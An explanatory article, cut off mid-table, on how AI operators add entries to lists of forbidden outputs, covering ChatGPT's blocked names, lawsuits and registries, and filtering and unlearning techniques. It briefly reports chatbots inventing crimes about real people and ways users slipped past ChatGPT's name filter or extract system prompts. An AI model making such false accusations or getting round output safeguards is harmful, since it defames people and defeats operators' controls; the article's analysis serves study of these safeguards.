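# Who gets to add entries to a deployed AI model's list of forbidden outputs

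## What a forbidden-output list is and who writes it now

A forbidden-output list is the set of things that a deployed AI model, or the software around it, must withhold whatever the user asks. Each entry on the list may be a person's name, a song, an image, or a subject described in words, such as how to make a nerve agent. The operator, which is the company that runs the model and applies the list, writes most entries itself and rarely publishes them. But many entries concern people outside the company, and some of these people ask for them, for instance because a chatbot has been accusing them of a crime in conversations with strangers.

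### The names that stopped ChatGPT

One of the few such lists to come into public view is OpenAI's short list of personal names for its chatbot, ChatGPT. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. The reply broke off, an error message appeared ("I'm unable to produce a response") and the chat ended. Within days, people on Reddit and other sites had found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reported that a reader had pointed out the block on Hood about a year and a half earlier.

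Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies how the internet is governed, was on the list and knew people at OpenAI, which also supports a data project at the library he directs. He asked them about it and reported their answers in *The Words That Stop ChatGPT in Its Tracks* (2024). They said ChatGPT treated a "tiny number" of names this way, either because of privacy requests or to avoid persistent hallucinations (false statements a model makes up). The block was a patch from early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's launch, and had stayed largely unchanged. OpenAI said something more refined was on its to-do list.

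OpenAI would discuss no individual case except Zittrain's. He had never objected to anything ChatGPT wrote about him. Apparently, the company had spot-checked the names of a few professors around 2023, and the checker saw something bad enough to put him on the list. OpenAI also explained the block on the name David Mayer, telling The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and had lifted that block by December 3.

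The evidence on the other four names is only circumstantial. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI resolved the dispute in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and this was "possibly" when the first name filter appeared. Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, wrote that month that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator, had publicised his requests that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from using his personal information. The explanations offered for Faber are only guesses.

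At the time, Techdirt accused Ars Technica of presenting a guess as fact. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica report, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the Hood settlement, and that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this. OpenAI's answers to Zittrain fit Edwards's account of the timing and general motive, but they do not tie any of the four names to a particular complaint, and a company's silence is weak confirmation. There is also some evidence against a simple rule that complainants get blocked. Zittrain's name was blocked although he had not complained, while ChatGPT wrote the name of Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, when Ars Technica tested it.

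The clearest case of a request leading to an entry involves a name outside the six. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, found in 2023 that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, and asked OpenAI to erase his data from the model. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, a study of the legal remedies for such falsehoods, write that OpenAI instead responded with a filter on his name, though the evidence for the filter is Hanff's own report. He thought this inadequate and demanded that the company delete the models, which it does not seem to have done.

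Whether the filter still runs in late 2026 is unclear. The latest known dated test is from April 2025, when the campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) repeatedly asked ChatGPT who Jonathan Turley was and received the same error message. In July 2026, Moon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* that the chatbot was declining to imitate well-known writers, living and dead. That restriction covers only imitation, so it is not evidence that the old name filter survives.

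### Where an operator can constrain output

An operator can enforce an entry at four points: during training, in the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, on the user's prompt, and on the model's reply. The choice affects how reliably the entry works, what it costs, and which products it covers.

Training changes the model most deeply. An operator can delete material about a person from the training data and train the model again, but this is expensive. Cheaper techniques, known as machine unlearning, try to remove the influence of particular documents from a finished model, but they make its other answers somewhat worse. Extrapolating from experiments on forgetting documents, Binns and Edwards expected performance to degrade significantly if erasure requests reached the hundreds of thousands. By comparison, they say Google processed about three million right-to-be-forgotten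 requests for its search engine in the first five years.

The more common method at this stage is fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples. Zittrain describes experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk prompting the model to give answers they consider unsafe, then supplying safer ones in the hope that it will answer similar questions more safely. Fine-tuning suits broad subjects better than individual names, because a model that has learned to avoid discussing particular people may become less useful for the many ordinary tasks that involve them.

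The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text and does not normally display. It could include a list of names to avoid. Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman, Hoang and colleagues (2023) tried something similar in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*. They chose famous scandals that ChatGPT had evidently learned about in training, told it in the prompt that the people involved had had erasure requests approved, and then asked about the events. ChatGPT followed the instruction. This method needs no retraining, and an operator could add a name in seconds. But it depends on the model complying every time, and a few test cases cannot show that it will. Users also sometimes manage to extract system prompts, and a leaked one would reveal the names of people who had asked to be forgotten.

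An input check examines the prompt before the model answers. It can refuse the request, rewrite it automatically, or ask the user to rephrase it. But it can miss a question that leads to a name without containing it. When Jonathan Zittrain asked ChatGPT who had founded Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which he co-founded, a check for his name would have let the prompt through because his name wasn't in it.

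ChatGPT stopped anyway, which suggests that its block was an output filter, software that inspects what the model has written and can halt it before the user sees the rest. The chat also ended when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, a request that would put the forbidden name only in the answer. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt ended the chat too, though an input check could also explain that result. ChatGPT carried on normally if the reply included Zittrain's middle initial, or if he had it write "banana" in place of his name. When ChatGPT did stop, it was sometimes just before his name and sometimes a couple of syllables in. Observers speculated that the check ran alongside the reply because holding back every answer for inspection would slow the service down.

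An advantage of an output filter is that no one has to predict what the model will write. Zittrain considers a coarse filter like this the only way to really cut out a particular word. But the filter does not change the model, which keeps any false associations it has learned about the person. Hanff objected to this.

The filter also doesn't cover other ways of using the model. ChatGPT is a consumer app, but OpenAI also sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive its reply. Ars Technica found that the blocked names had no effect in the API or in OpenAI's testing site for developers. In *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, a note on the Ars Technica report, the software developer Willison (2024) also located the problem only in the consumer apps. This is what one would expect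 if the filter is part of the app, since API requests never reach it. A person whose name OpenAI blocks in ChatGPT could therefore still turn up, with the same invented crimes attached, in another firm's product built on the same model. An entry made through training would carry over to that product, but one in the standing instructions might not, because the firm may write its own instructions, as Microsoft may do when it uses OpenAI's technology in its search engine Bing.

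### Outside requests and their precedents

A registrant is a person or body outside the company that asks for an entry. Hanff was one by his own account, and Scorza probably was. Zittrain's entry had no registrant, and Mayer's may have begun with a piece of software. OpenAI's list was also not a registry, which is a list that someone other than the operator keeps and that one or more operators consult. Without a registry, a person who wants the same protection from five chatbots has to approach five companies. A registry could apply a single request to all five chatbots, but it could also spread a mistaken entry to all of them.

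The oldest widely used way for outsiders to get material removed from the internet is notice and takedown, in which a complaint about a specific item obliges or induces a service to remove it. Under EU law, a service that hosts its users' material can avoid liability for it by acting quickly once it knows of a problem. A notice supplies that knowledge, and the host can usually avoid risk by complying. US law gives hosts near-total immunity for most of what their users post, but copyright is an exception and has had a similar takedown procedure since 1998. European privacy requests to search engines work in much the same way. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) explains that since a 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, people have been able to submit a form listing the web addresses they want a search engine to drop from its results.

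All these procedures depend on an item already existing at some address. A chatbot's answer does not exist until a user asks for it, and the next user may get a different one. Binns and Edwards note that the cases also differ legally, because the EU protection covers content that users provide, whereas the answers come from the operator's own model. They compare the practical difficulty to a 2009 English libel case over text snippets in Google's search results, in which the judge observed that nobody can "merely press a button to ensure the offending words never appear again". A registrant who approaches a model's operator is therefore asking for something closer to staydown, a duty to keep matching material from reappearing after its first removal.

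Services that host uploads carry out staydown through content matching. A rights holder supplies a reference copy of a song, film or photograph, and the service computes and stores a fingerprint of it, a short code that lets software recognise copies and sometimes near-copies. The service then fingerprints every new upload and compares the result with the stored codes. If the similarity passes a set threshold, the service blocks the upload or takes another step its rules prescribe. YouTube's Content ID, which dates from 2007, works broadly like this. An operator could run the same comparison on a model's output, and the method would carry over fairly directly for songs and images. It carries over less well to names, where the only thing to match is a string of letters that many people may share, and hardly at all to a subject such as nerve agents, where an answer can be dangerous without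 resembling any reference file.

Whoever keeps a forbidden-output list has to decide whose requests to act on and how people should submit them. OpenAI evidently acted on some privacy requests and also added names that nobody had submitted. The keeper then has to check whether the person asking has a good claim, and turn the request into a rule that software can apply. Almost any rule will also withhold some lawful output, so the keeper must decide how much of this to accept. In Ars Technica's example, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Someone has to decide whether to tell the people an entry affects, and where they can object. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him, and in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) he complained of "little recourse or response". The keeper must also decide what to publish. Zittrain wants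 an independent record of such interventions, but a complete list would expose the names that some registrants wanted hidden. Each of these decisions is harder when the registrant is a specialist body that cannot share its evidence with the operator, or a government that can punish a refusal.

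## How people and rights holders get an entry added today

No public office takes requests for entries on a model's forbidden-output list. A songwriter who wants a chatbot to stop reciting her lyrics can sue the operator, negotiate with it, fill in its request form, record her wishes in an outside registry, or complain under an EU code of practice. These routes differ most in what happens when the operator refuses.

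### Demands under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that a company correct or erase inaccurate data about them. A request is normally free and doesn't require a lawyer. The person has to say who they are and what is wrong, and the company decides whether to make the change. If it refuses, the person can go to court or complain to the national data protection authority, which can order a change and impose a fine.

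Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who founded the privacy group noyb, asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him. According to a complaint that noyb filed in April 2024, reported by Fortune (2024), OpenAI told him this was impossible. By noyb's account, the company could block answers to prompts containing his name, but this would also block everything else about him, so a public figure could remove one error only by losing all the correct information too.

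OpenAI also has a form for removing personal data, which asks for the prompts that produced the answer. The Decoder judged that the form could reduce the damage from false statements but would not solve the problem.

A person may want false information about them deleted even after the model stops repeating it. ChatGPT had told a user that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had murdered two of his children. By the time noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, OpenAI had updated the model and the claim no longer appeared. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, noyb argued that the false information might still be in the training data, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete it and fine-tune the model. Alexander Hanff had objected to the filter on his name for much the same reason.

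Regulators have not shown that they can make it expensive for a company to refuse a request. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. The fine was the obvious example for anyone warning OpenAI about the cost of ignoring correction requests, although it was not based on one person's request.

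### A defamation claim against Google

In Germany, a publishing house recently got a much firmer result from defamation law. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's model writes above its search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", and the overview for that search began with "Yes". It then described subscription traps, demands for money already paid and frequent changes of name. Its first listed source was a law firm's warning about a different company, and none of the linked pages connected the publisher with that company.

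The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on February 2, demanding that it stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 the search still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later searches returned different overviews, including a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The publisher still went to court, because under German law the risk that a company will repeat an unlawful statement usually counts as over only once the company signs a binding promise with a penalty for breaking it.

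On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court granted most of what the publisher asked for (LG München I, 2026). German courts normally treat a search engine as an intermediary that has to act only once someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich judges denied Google that protection, reasoning that the overview was Google's own statement because its model had structured and combined the material and added claims that no source made. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as very unusual.

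The judges did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained twice. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. They said that Google can compare its summary with its source pages without contacting anyone, and that a narrower duty would leave some victims with no one to sue, because the owners of those pages never made the statement.

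The resulting order bars Google from making eight assertions about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publisher had asked for ten about itself, and the court left out two. Unlike a name filter, the order lets Google name both companies and write other things about them. It is interim, and Google said it would appeal, Security Management reported.

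People elsewhere may not get the same result. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued after ChatGPT made up an accusation that he had embezzled money. The court's reasons included that ChatGPT warned users about errors and that the journalist who received the accusation had not believed it. A person who loses such a case gets an entry only if the operator chooses to add one.

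### GEMA and the nine songs

Copyright owners have won broader orders. GEMA, the German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Before filing the lawsuit, it signed special agreements with the songs' lyricists and publishers in late 2024 so that OpenAI could not easily dispute its right to sue, and its lawyers sent a warning letter in November.

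GEMA's evidence was a set of chats in which its lawyers asked ChatGPT questions such as what the chorus of a given song was, with web search turned off. Some of the chats used customised versions of ChatGPT whose instructions described them as experts able to reproduce lyrics correctly and completely. The lawyers then compared the answers with the original lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that this comparison was enough to convince the court that the model had memorised the lyrics, meaning that its parameters held them in reproducible form. GEMA therefore did not need to know what was in the training data.

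LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a judgment of November 11, 2025, bans OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, in whole, in part or in altered form, and from reproducing them inside its models. Each breach can cost up to €250,000. OpenAI could try to meet the first ban with an output filter, but not the second, which applies to the model itself. According to the judgment, researchers have found no method that fully prevents a model from producing memorised text, whatever the user types.

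OpenAI wanted the court to make GEMA post a large security before enforcing the order. It argued that it would have to shut the models down for about 18 months until the appeal and would lose profits. The judges replied that, by OpenAI's account, training a new model takes six months, and that OpenAI could reasonably be expected to do so. They set the security at €200,000 for each ban and allowed no grace period.

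The judges held OpenAI responsible because simple prompts had produced the lyrics, but said that responsibility could pass to a user who provokes an infringing answer. An operator that must add an entry after such a ruling may therefore not have to stop every user who is determined to get around it.

GEMA also sued the music generator Suno, and on July 31, 2026 the same court banned it from reproducing six compositions. The evidence was more contestable in this case. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, GEMA entered each prompt between four and 176 times. The prompts contained the song's title, its lyrics and a style, but nothing about melody or rhythm. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) adds that GEMA documented the outputs most like the originals. The court still considered the prompts simple, and Morrison Foerster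 expects that finding to be a focus of any appeal. An output that appears once in 176 attempts is weaker evidence of what ordinary users will see than one that appears every time.

Neither judgment is final. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the earlier one as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Other courts may also see the technology differently. The English High Court, for example, found no memorisation in the image model that Getty Images sued Stability AI over. Even if GEMA wins completely, the two judgments cover only nine lyrics and six compositions from its vast catalogue. The hit "Atemlos" is in both, because GEMA had to sue one operator over the words and another over the tune.

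### An agreement that a judge can enforce

A group of American music publishers obtained wider coverage by settling part of a lawsuit. Concord, several Universal companies and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that its model Claude reproduced their lyrics. They listed 500 compositions but said they controlled millions. While waiting for a ruling on a preliminary injunction, the two sides agreed on how Anthropic would treat lyrics in Claude's output. On January 2, 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) made the agreement an order, the *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion*.

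Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against infringing output and to apply them consistently to the text going into and coming out of its future models. It may change how they work, as long as this does not make them materially less effective. If the publishers find that lyrics are getting through, they send Anthropic a written notice. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, and the publishers must cooperate in good faith. Anthropic then gives a detailed written answer that either explains when and how it will fix the problem or states clearly that it will not. The publishers can ask the judge to step in at any point.

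This is the best-designed existing route. The publishers can send a notice about any lyric they own or control, including songs outside the original 500, without first proving infringement at a trial. A refusal has to be explicit and in writing, so a judge can review it. But the order doesn't specify a number of days for any step, how similar an output has to be to a lyric, or what proof a notice needs.

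Only the publishers in the case can use the procedure, and only while the case lasts, so an independent songwriter with the same complaint cannot use it. The publishers had leverage because they could afford years of litigation and had an injunction motion pending. *Judge Lee grants order by stipulation re*, on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, pointed out that the agreement also left their objection to training unresolved. In March 2025 the judge refused to ban such training while the case continued.

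### Sora and the operator's own form

Most people will never have that leverage, so their practical choice is the operator's own procedure. An operator can change that procedure quickly, as OpenAI did with its video generator Sora 2. When the app launched on September 30, 2025, copyrighted characters could appear in its videos unless their owners asked OpenAI to exclude them. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not accept a blanket request covering all of a studio's or an artist's work. A living person's face and voice, by contrast, were supposed to appear only if that person had recorded them for the purpose and given permission.

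Videos of famous cartoon characters spread immediately, and the studios objected that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not theirs. On October 3, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that rights holders would get more detailed control over characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". He also expected some videos to get through that shouldn't.

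Neither rule covered people who had died, since they could not give permission and OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures. After users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI and King's estate announced jointly on October 16 that the company had paused depictions of him at the estate's request. OpenAI said that representatives of other public figures could also ask it to exclude them. The announcement did not specify what a representative had to prove, how long a decision would take or where to appeal. OpenAI decided each request, and an estate it turned down could only go to the press or a lawyer.

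An estate may have had little legal leverage over OpenAI, since US states differ on whether rights over a person's likeness survive death. OpenAI's quick response suggests that public embarrassment was a large part of why it acted. Pressure of this kind favours famous registrants. The King estate got a joint announcement, which an unknown person's family probably would not have.

The controls did not last long. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, which had alarmed Hollywood (AP, 2026). It also ruled out video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), which attributed the decision to scarce computing power and a turn towards business customers. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a company statement that also mentions demand for computing power. OpenAI had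 presented additional safety tools for the app only two days earlier, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*.

OpenAI scheduled the app to close on April 26 and the API on September 24, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. Outside developers could therefore keep offering Sora's videos for five months after OpenAI's own app closed. The permissions ended abruptly, along with the prohibitions. Disney had agreed in December 2025 to license its characters for Sora and ChatGPT's image generator, alongside a planned investment of $1 billion, but VentureBeat (2026) relayed a report that the deal was off.

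It is not publicly known whether OpenAI applies its Sora exclusions to the image generator. An owner who listed characters for Sora has no public assurance that the list will apply to the company's next product.

### A registry that operators may ignore

RSL Media, a nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, wants people to state their wishes once for every AI company. It launched its Human Consent Registry at the European Parliament on June 23, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026). The registry is free and open to people in the United States and the EU who verify their identity, according to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches 'Human Consent Registry' to Help Protect Your Likeness*.

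A registrant chooses one of three settings: allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. The registry began with identity, which includes a person's name, image, voice and movement, according to the launch text in the Nelson Meers Foundation's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett Launches Human Consent Registry to Protect Identity*. The underlying standard also covers creative works, fictional characters and trademarks. The law firm Venable notes in *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) that the standard doesn't specify how to treat a jointly owned song or a character that belongs to a studio. Verifying who a registrant is would not settle those questions.

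Registrants decide what their records say, but operators don't have to check the registry, and ignoring it gives registrants no new right to sue. No AI company appears to have said publicly that it queries the registry. RSL Media's founders claim that more than 1,500 organisations support the older web standard on which it builds, but supporting a standard for web pages doesn't commit a company to checking a list of people before generating a video.

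Venable expects responsible companies to consult the registry to protect their reputations, but heise online's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* says the effect depends on whether AI providers read and enforce the signals. For now, a record is most useful as evidence. *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU* (Newman, 2026) reports that the registry would produce timestamped records that regulators and rights holders could use to challenge a company. The records would matter more if Congress passed the NO FAKES bill, which would create a federal right over a person's voice and likeness.

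Even if everyone consulted a registry, studios could use it against the people it is meant to protect. Venable warns that a studio could make broad AI permissions a condition of employment. An actor would then set the registry to "allowed with terms" because the contract required it, and the record would look like free consent.

### The complaint channel in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives copyright owners a route that binds some operators. Companies sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made no commitment on copyright.

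A company that signs the copyright chapter must name a contact point and accept electronic complaints from rights holders and their representatives, including collecting societies such as GEMA. A complaint must be precise and backed by evidence, and it must allege that the company has broken one of the chapter's commitments. One commitment is to use proportionate safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. A publisher could therefore complain that a model reproduces its novel, and the operator might add an entry in response, but the code doesn't entitle the publisher to that remedy.

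The operator decides the complaint. It must act diligently, not arbitrarily, and within a reasonable time, but may disregard clearly unfounded complaints and repeats of one it has already answered. The code does not require the operator to put a refusal in writing, as Anthropic must for the music publishers, and it provides no appeal. A dissatisfied owner can sue or alert the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises model providers but has no duty to rule on individual complaints.

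Signing the code doesn't protect the operator in court either. In the Suno case, the Munich judges noted that, under the code's own terms, following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law. An owner with the money to sue loses nothing by complaining first. An owner who can't afford to sue can do little more than send a complaint, which the company has promised to read.

### Three possible defaults

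These routes reflect a choice about what a model should do before anyone requests an entry. An operator can block protected material until its owner gives permission, allow it until someone registers an objection, or refuse outside entries unless a court orders them.

The argument for blocking first is that a company that profits from a character or a voice should ask permission, as a film studio does. Owners then don't have to watch every new product, and they can sell licences. Suno made a licensing deal with the German music company BMG within two weeks of losing to GEMA. Under this default, operators pay for licences and administration, and users lose parodies, quotations and commentary that the law would have allowed. Small creators would still have to register, because software can't recognise an obscure illustrator's character unless someone has supplied it, while Disney would get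 protection from the first day. Faces are easier, because an operator can refuse realistic videos of any identifiable person who has not enrolled. The rule would be absurd for text about people, because a chatbot could not discuss a prime minister without the prime minister's consent.

Allowing material until someone objects keeps far more available than requiring permission first. Many owners will never mind, some will welcome the attention, and the operator can spend its effort on the entries that people care about. But people who do mind have to learn that a product exists, find its form and repeat the process for each competitor. By then the harm may have happened, as it had with the videos of King. A registry that operators had to consult would remove much of the repetition, but it would not help someone who doesn't know that a chatbot is accusing them of murder.

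A court-order rule protects best against bad entries, because a judge hears both sides, gives reasons and can narrow an excessive claim, as the Munich court did when it removed two assertions from the publisher's list. But it burdens the claimant with expense and, above all, delay. The publisher waited almost four months from its first letter to an interim order. GEMA waited a year from its warning letter to a judgment, and by then OpenAI had withdrawn one of the two models in the case from ChatGPT in Germany. Meanwhile, the operator can leave the material up, and it loses very little by doing so if few people sue.

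The court-order rule is hardest to defend for false accusations against private people. An entry that blocks only the accusation removes little that anyone has a right to read, and someone can lose a job during a delay of a few months. The arguments are more evenly balanced for songs and characters, because an entry that blocks a copy can easily block a parody too.

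## Turning a request into a rule a filter can apply

A takedown notice to a website identifies a file, which the host can compare with the original and delete. A notice to a model's operator concerns future outputs. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, explain that each output may resemble the work in a different way. One might quote a song's chorus, while another gives the whole song with several words changed.

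Copyright owners will probably identify individual works, or hand over large catalogues as they do for YouTube's Content ID, and demand that the operator block any output substantially similar to them. But courts judge substantial similarity case by case, and a filter needs a test it can run on every answer.

### Why an operator can't delete one item

A website stores its copy of a song in one place, but training a model spreads the song's influence across billions of parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output. The same parameters also hold what the model learned from everything else. Lee and colleagues describe removing one example's influence as an unsolved research problem. The safest option is to retrain the model without the song, which they consider "completely unworkable" for each new notice. Deleting the song from the training dataset is easy, but it doesn't change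 models already trained on it.

Operators therefore mostly leave the model unchanged and put controls around it. This works only while the operator also runs the model. If a company publishes the parameters, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter or fine-tune it until its guardrails disappear.

### Matching text

Most filters apply the same general rule. Software computes a score, s, for how closely an output resembles an entry, and blocks the output if

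s(output, entry) ≥ t

where t is the threshold. A lower threshold catches more copies, but also more lawful text. The techniques differ in how they compute s and in what the registrant has to supply.

The narrowest technique looks for an exact string. The registrant supplies a name or phrase, and s is 1 if the output contains it and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's filter on personal names apparently worked like this, which would explain why it missed unlisted spellings and blocked other people with the same name. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter that does something similar with longer text. According to *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024), it compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub and hides any match or near match.

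For a song or an article, the registrant supplies the full text and the software cuts it into short overlapping sequences of words. Suppose a songwriter registers the line "The lamp in the harbour window burned until the boats came home", which has 12 words and therefore seven six-word sequences. Let the score s be the share of an output's six-word sequences that also occur in the entry, and let the threshold t be 0.5. If the model writes "ships" instead of "boats", four of the seven sequences still match, so s is about 0.57 and the filter blocks the line. If the model instead changes only "burned" to "glowed", one sequence matches, so s is about 0.14 and the line passes, even though this version also differs from the original by a single word.

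A stricter rule could block any output that shares one sequence with the entry. This would catch both versions, but not a paraphrase. And if the song contained "at the end of the day", the filter would block every answer that used that phrase.

A large catalogue contains billions of such sequences, and the software has to check new text against them while the user waits. One solution is a Bloom filter, a compact store made of a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a new sequence, it computes the positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is definitely not in the store. If all of them are 1, the sequence is probably in the store, but other entries may have set the same bits by coincidence.

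A Bloom filter never misses a sequence on the list, but it sometimes flags one that isn't there. About 15 bits per sequence keep these false hits below one in a thousand checks. The filter doesn't contain the text, so an operator could screen for an unpublished novel without keeping a copy of it. But entries share bits, so to remove one from a basic Bloom filter, the operator has to rebuild the whole filter.

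### Matching images and meanings

For images, the registrant supplies a file and the software computes a fingerprint. To make a simple kind, known as a perceptual hash, the software shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average. This gives 64 bits, most of which stay the same if someone resizes the picture or adjusts its colours.

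Suppose a studio registers a still from a cartoon, s is the share of matching bits in a 64-bit fingerprint, and t is 0.9. A model produces nearly the same frame, and its fingerprint differs in four bits. The score is 60/64, or about 0.94, so the filter blocks the picture. The model then draws the same character running through a different scene, and 30 bits differ. The score is 34/64, or about 0.53, so the picture passes. Two unrelated pictures would match in about half their bits anyway, so the fingerprint has detected no resemblance. It can also wrongly match two simple pictures with the same layout, such as two sunsets over the sea. Lee and colleagues note that the major social networks already use perceptual hashes to stop uploads of known material. They think AI companies could at least do the same with outputs, though this would solve only part of the problem.

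Embeddings can catch looser resemblances. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or picture, and items with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The registrant supplies the same reference copy as before, but the filter can recognise a paraphrase or a new pose. However, copyright protects expression, not meaning, so two newspapers' reports of the same fire could score very high although neither copied the other. The filter could also miss a copied verse in a long original essay, because a single list summarises the whole essay.

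A trained classifier learns a category from labelled examples, and s is its estimate of the probability that an output belongs to that category. The registrant has to supply the examples, or a description clear enough for someone else to label examples from it. A classifier for the cartoon character might give the running picture 0.95 and block it, but it might give a parody the same score. A classifier doesn't need a reference copy, so it also suits a subject such as nerve agents, although some of the best examples of dangerous answers may be secret.

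A classifier might also be the best way to comply with the Munich court's order against Google, which bars only particular assertions about a publisher. A string filter would achieve very little because it could block only one wording of an accusation. A classifier could check whether an overview accuses the publisher of running subscription traps, however Google's model phrases it. But nobody can tell from reading the entry exactly which sentences the classifier will block.

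### Instructing or retraining the model

For a standing instruction, the registrant supplies a name, title or description, the operator puts it in the system prompt, and the model has to apply it without a score or threshold. Some instructions don't mention individual works. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, had an instruction not to reply with anything that violates the copyright in books, news articles or song lyrics. An instruction like this can cover material that nobody has registered, but the model may fail to follow it in some conversations, or refuse to quote a song whose copyright expired long ago.

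Unlearning changes the model itself. The registrant supplies the full work, which goes into a "forget set", and the operator assembles a "retain set" of similar material that the model should still handle well. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the forget set worse. A variant called gradient difference minimises

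L = −L(forget) + L(retain)

where each term on the right is the model's average prediction error on that set. This pushes the error up on the registered work and down on everything in the retain set. Unlearning can't help if the chatbot finds the work through a web search and copies it from the page. It can also damage knowledge that the work shares with other texts, and this damage has been its main weakness in tests.

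### Tests on news articles and books

Wei and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of these methods for text. They assumed that copyright owners had given the operator a blocklist of works. A good method would stop the model from reproducing those works but still let it state the facts in them, which copyright doesn't protect.

The works were CNN articles and book chapters. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the articles so that it would memorise them. In another, they put the text into the prompt, as a search tool would, and also tested the 70-billion-parameter version. They gave the model the opening of a passage and compared its continuation with the original on eight measures. Two were based on exact matches, five on near copies, and one on embeddings. They combined the results into a win rate, the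 probability that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a random passage and measure. This is a relative score, so a win rate of 60% doesn't mean the method stopped 60% of the copying.

To find out what the model still knew, they asked it questions about the articles and scored the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. The memorisation test gave these results:

| Method | Win rate against copying | Score on facts in the articles | Speed |
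|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5% | 1.00 |
| Word-sequence filter (MemFree) | 24.8% | 36.2% | 0.94 |
| Standing instruction | 54.1% | 33.4% | 1.00 |
| Steering away from the closest listed passage (R-CAD) | 41.7% | 40.5%, or 5.7% if it finds the article in question | 0.53 |
| Unlearning (four methods) | 30.3% to 66.2% | 16.9% to 28.3% | 1.00 |

MemFree checks each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. If the token would complete a listed sequence, the model uses its next most likely token instead. This barely helped, because the model often made a spelling mistake or added a space and then continued the article. R-CAD uses embeddings to find the listed passage closest to the prompt, then lowers the probability of the words that this passage makes likely, but it halved the model's speed.

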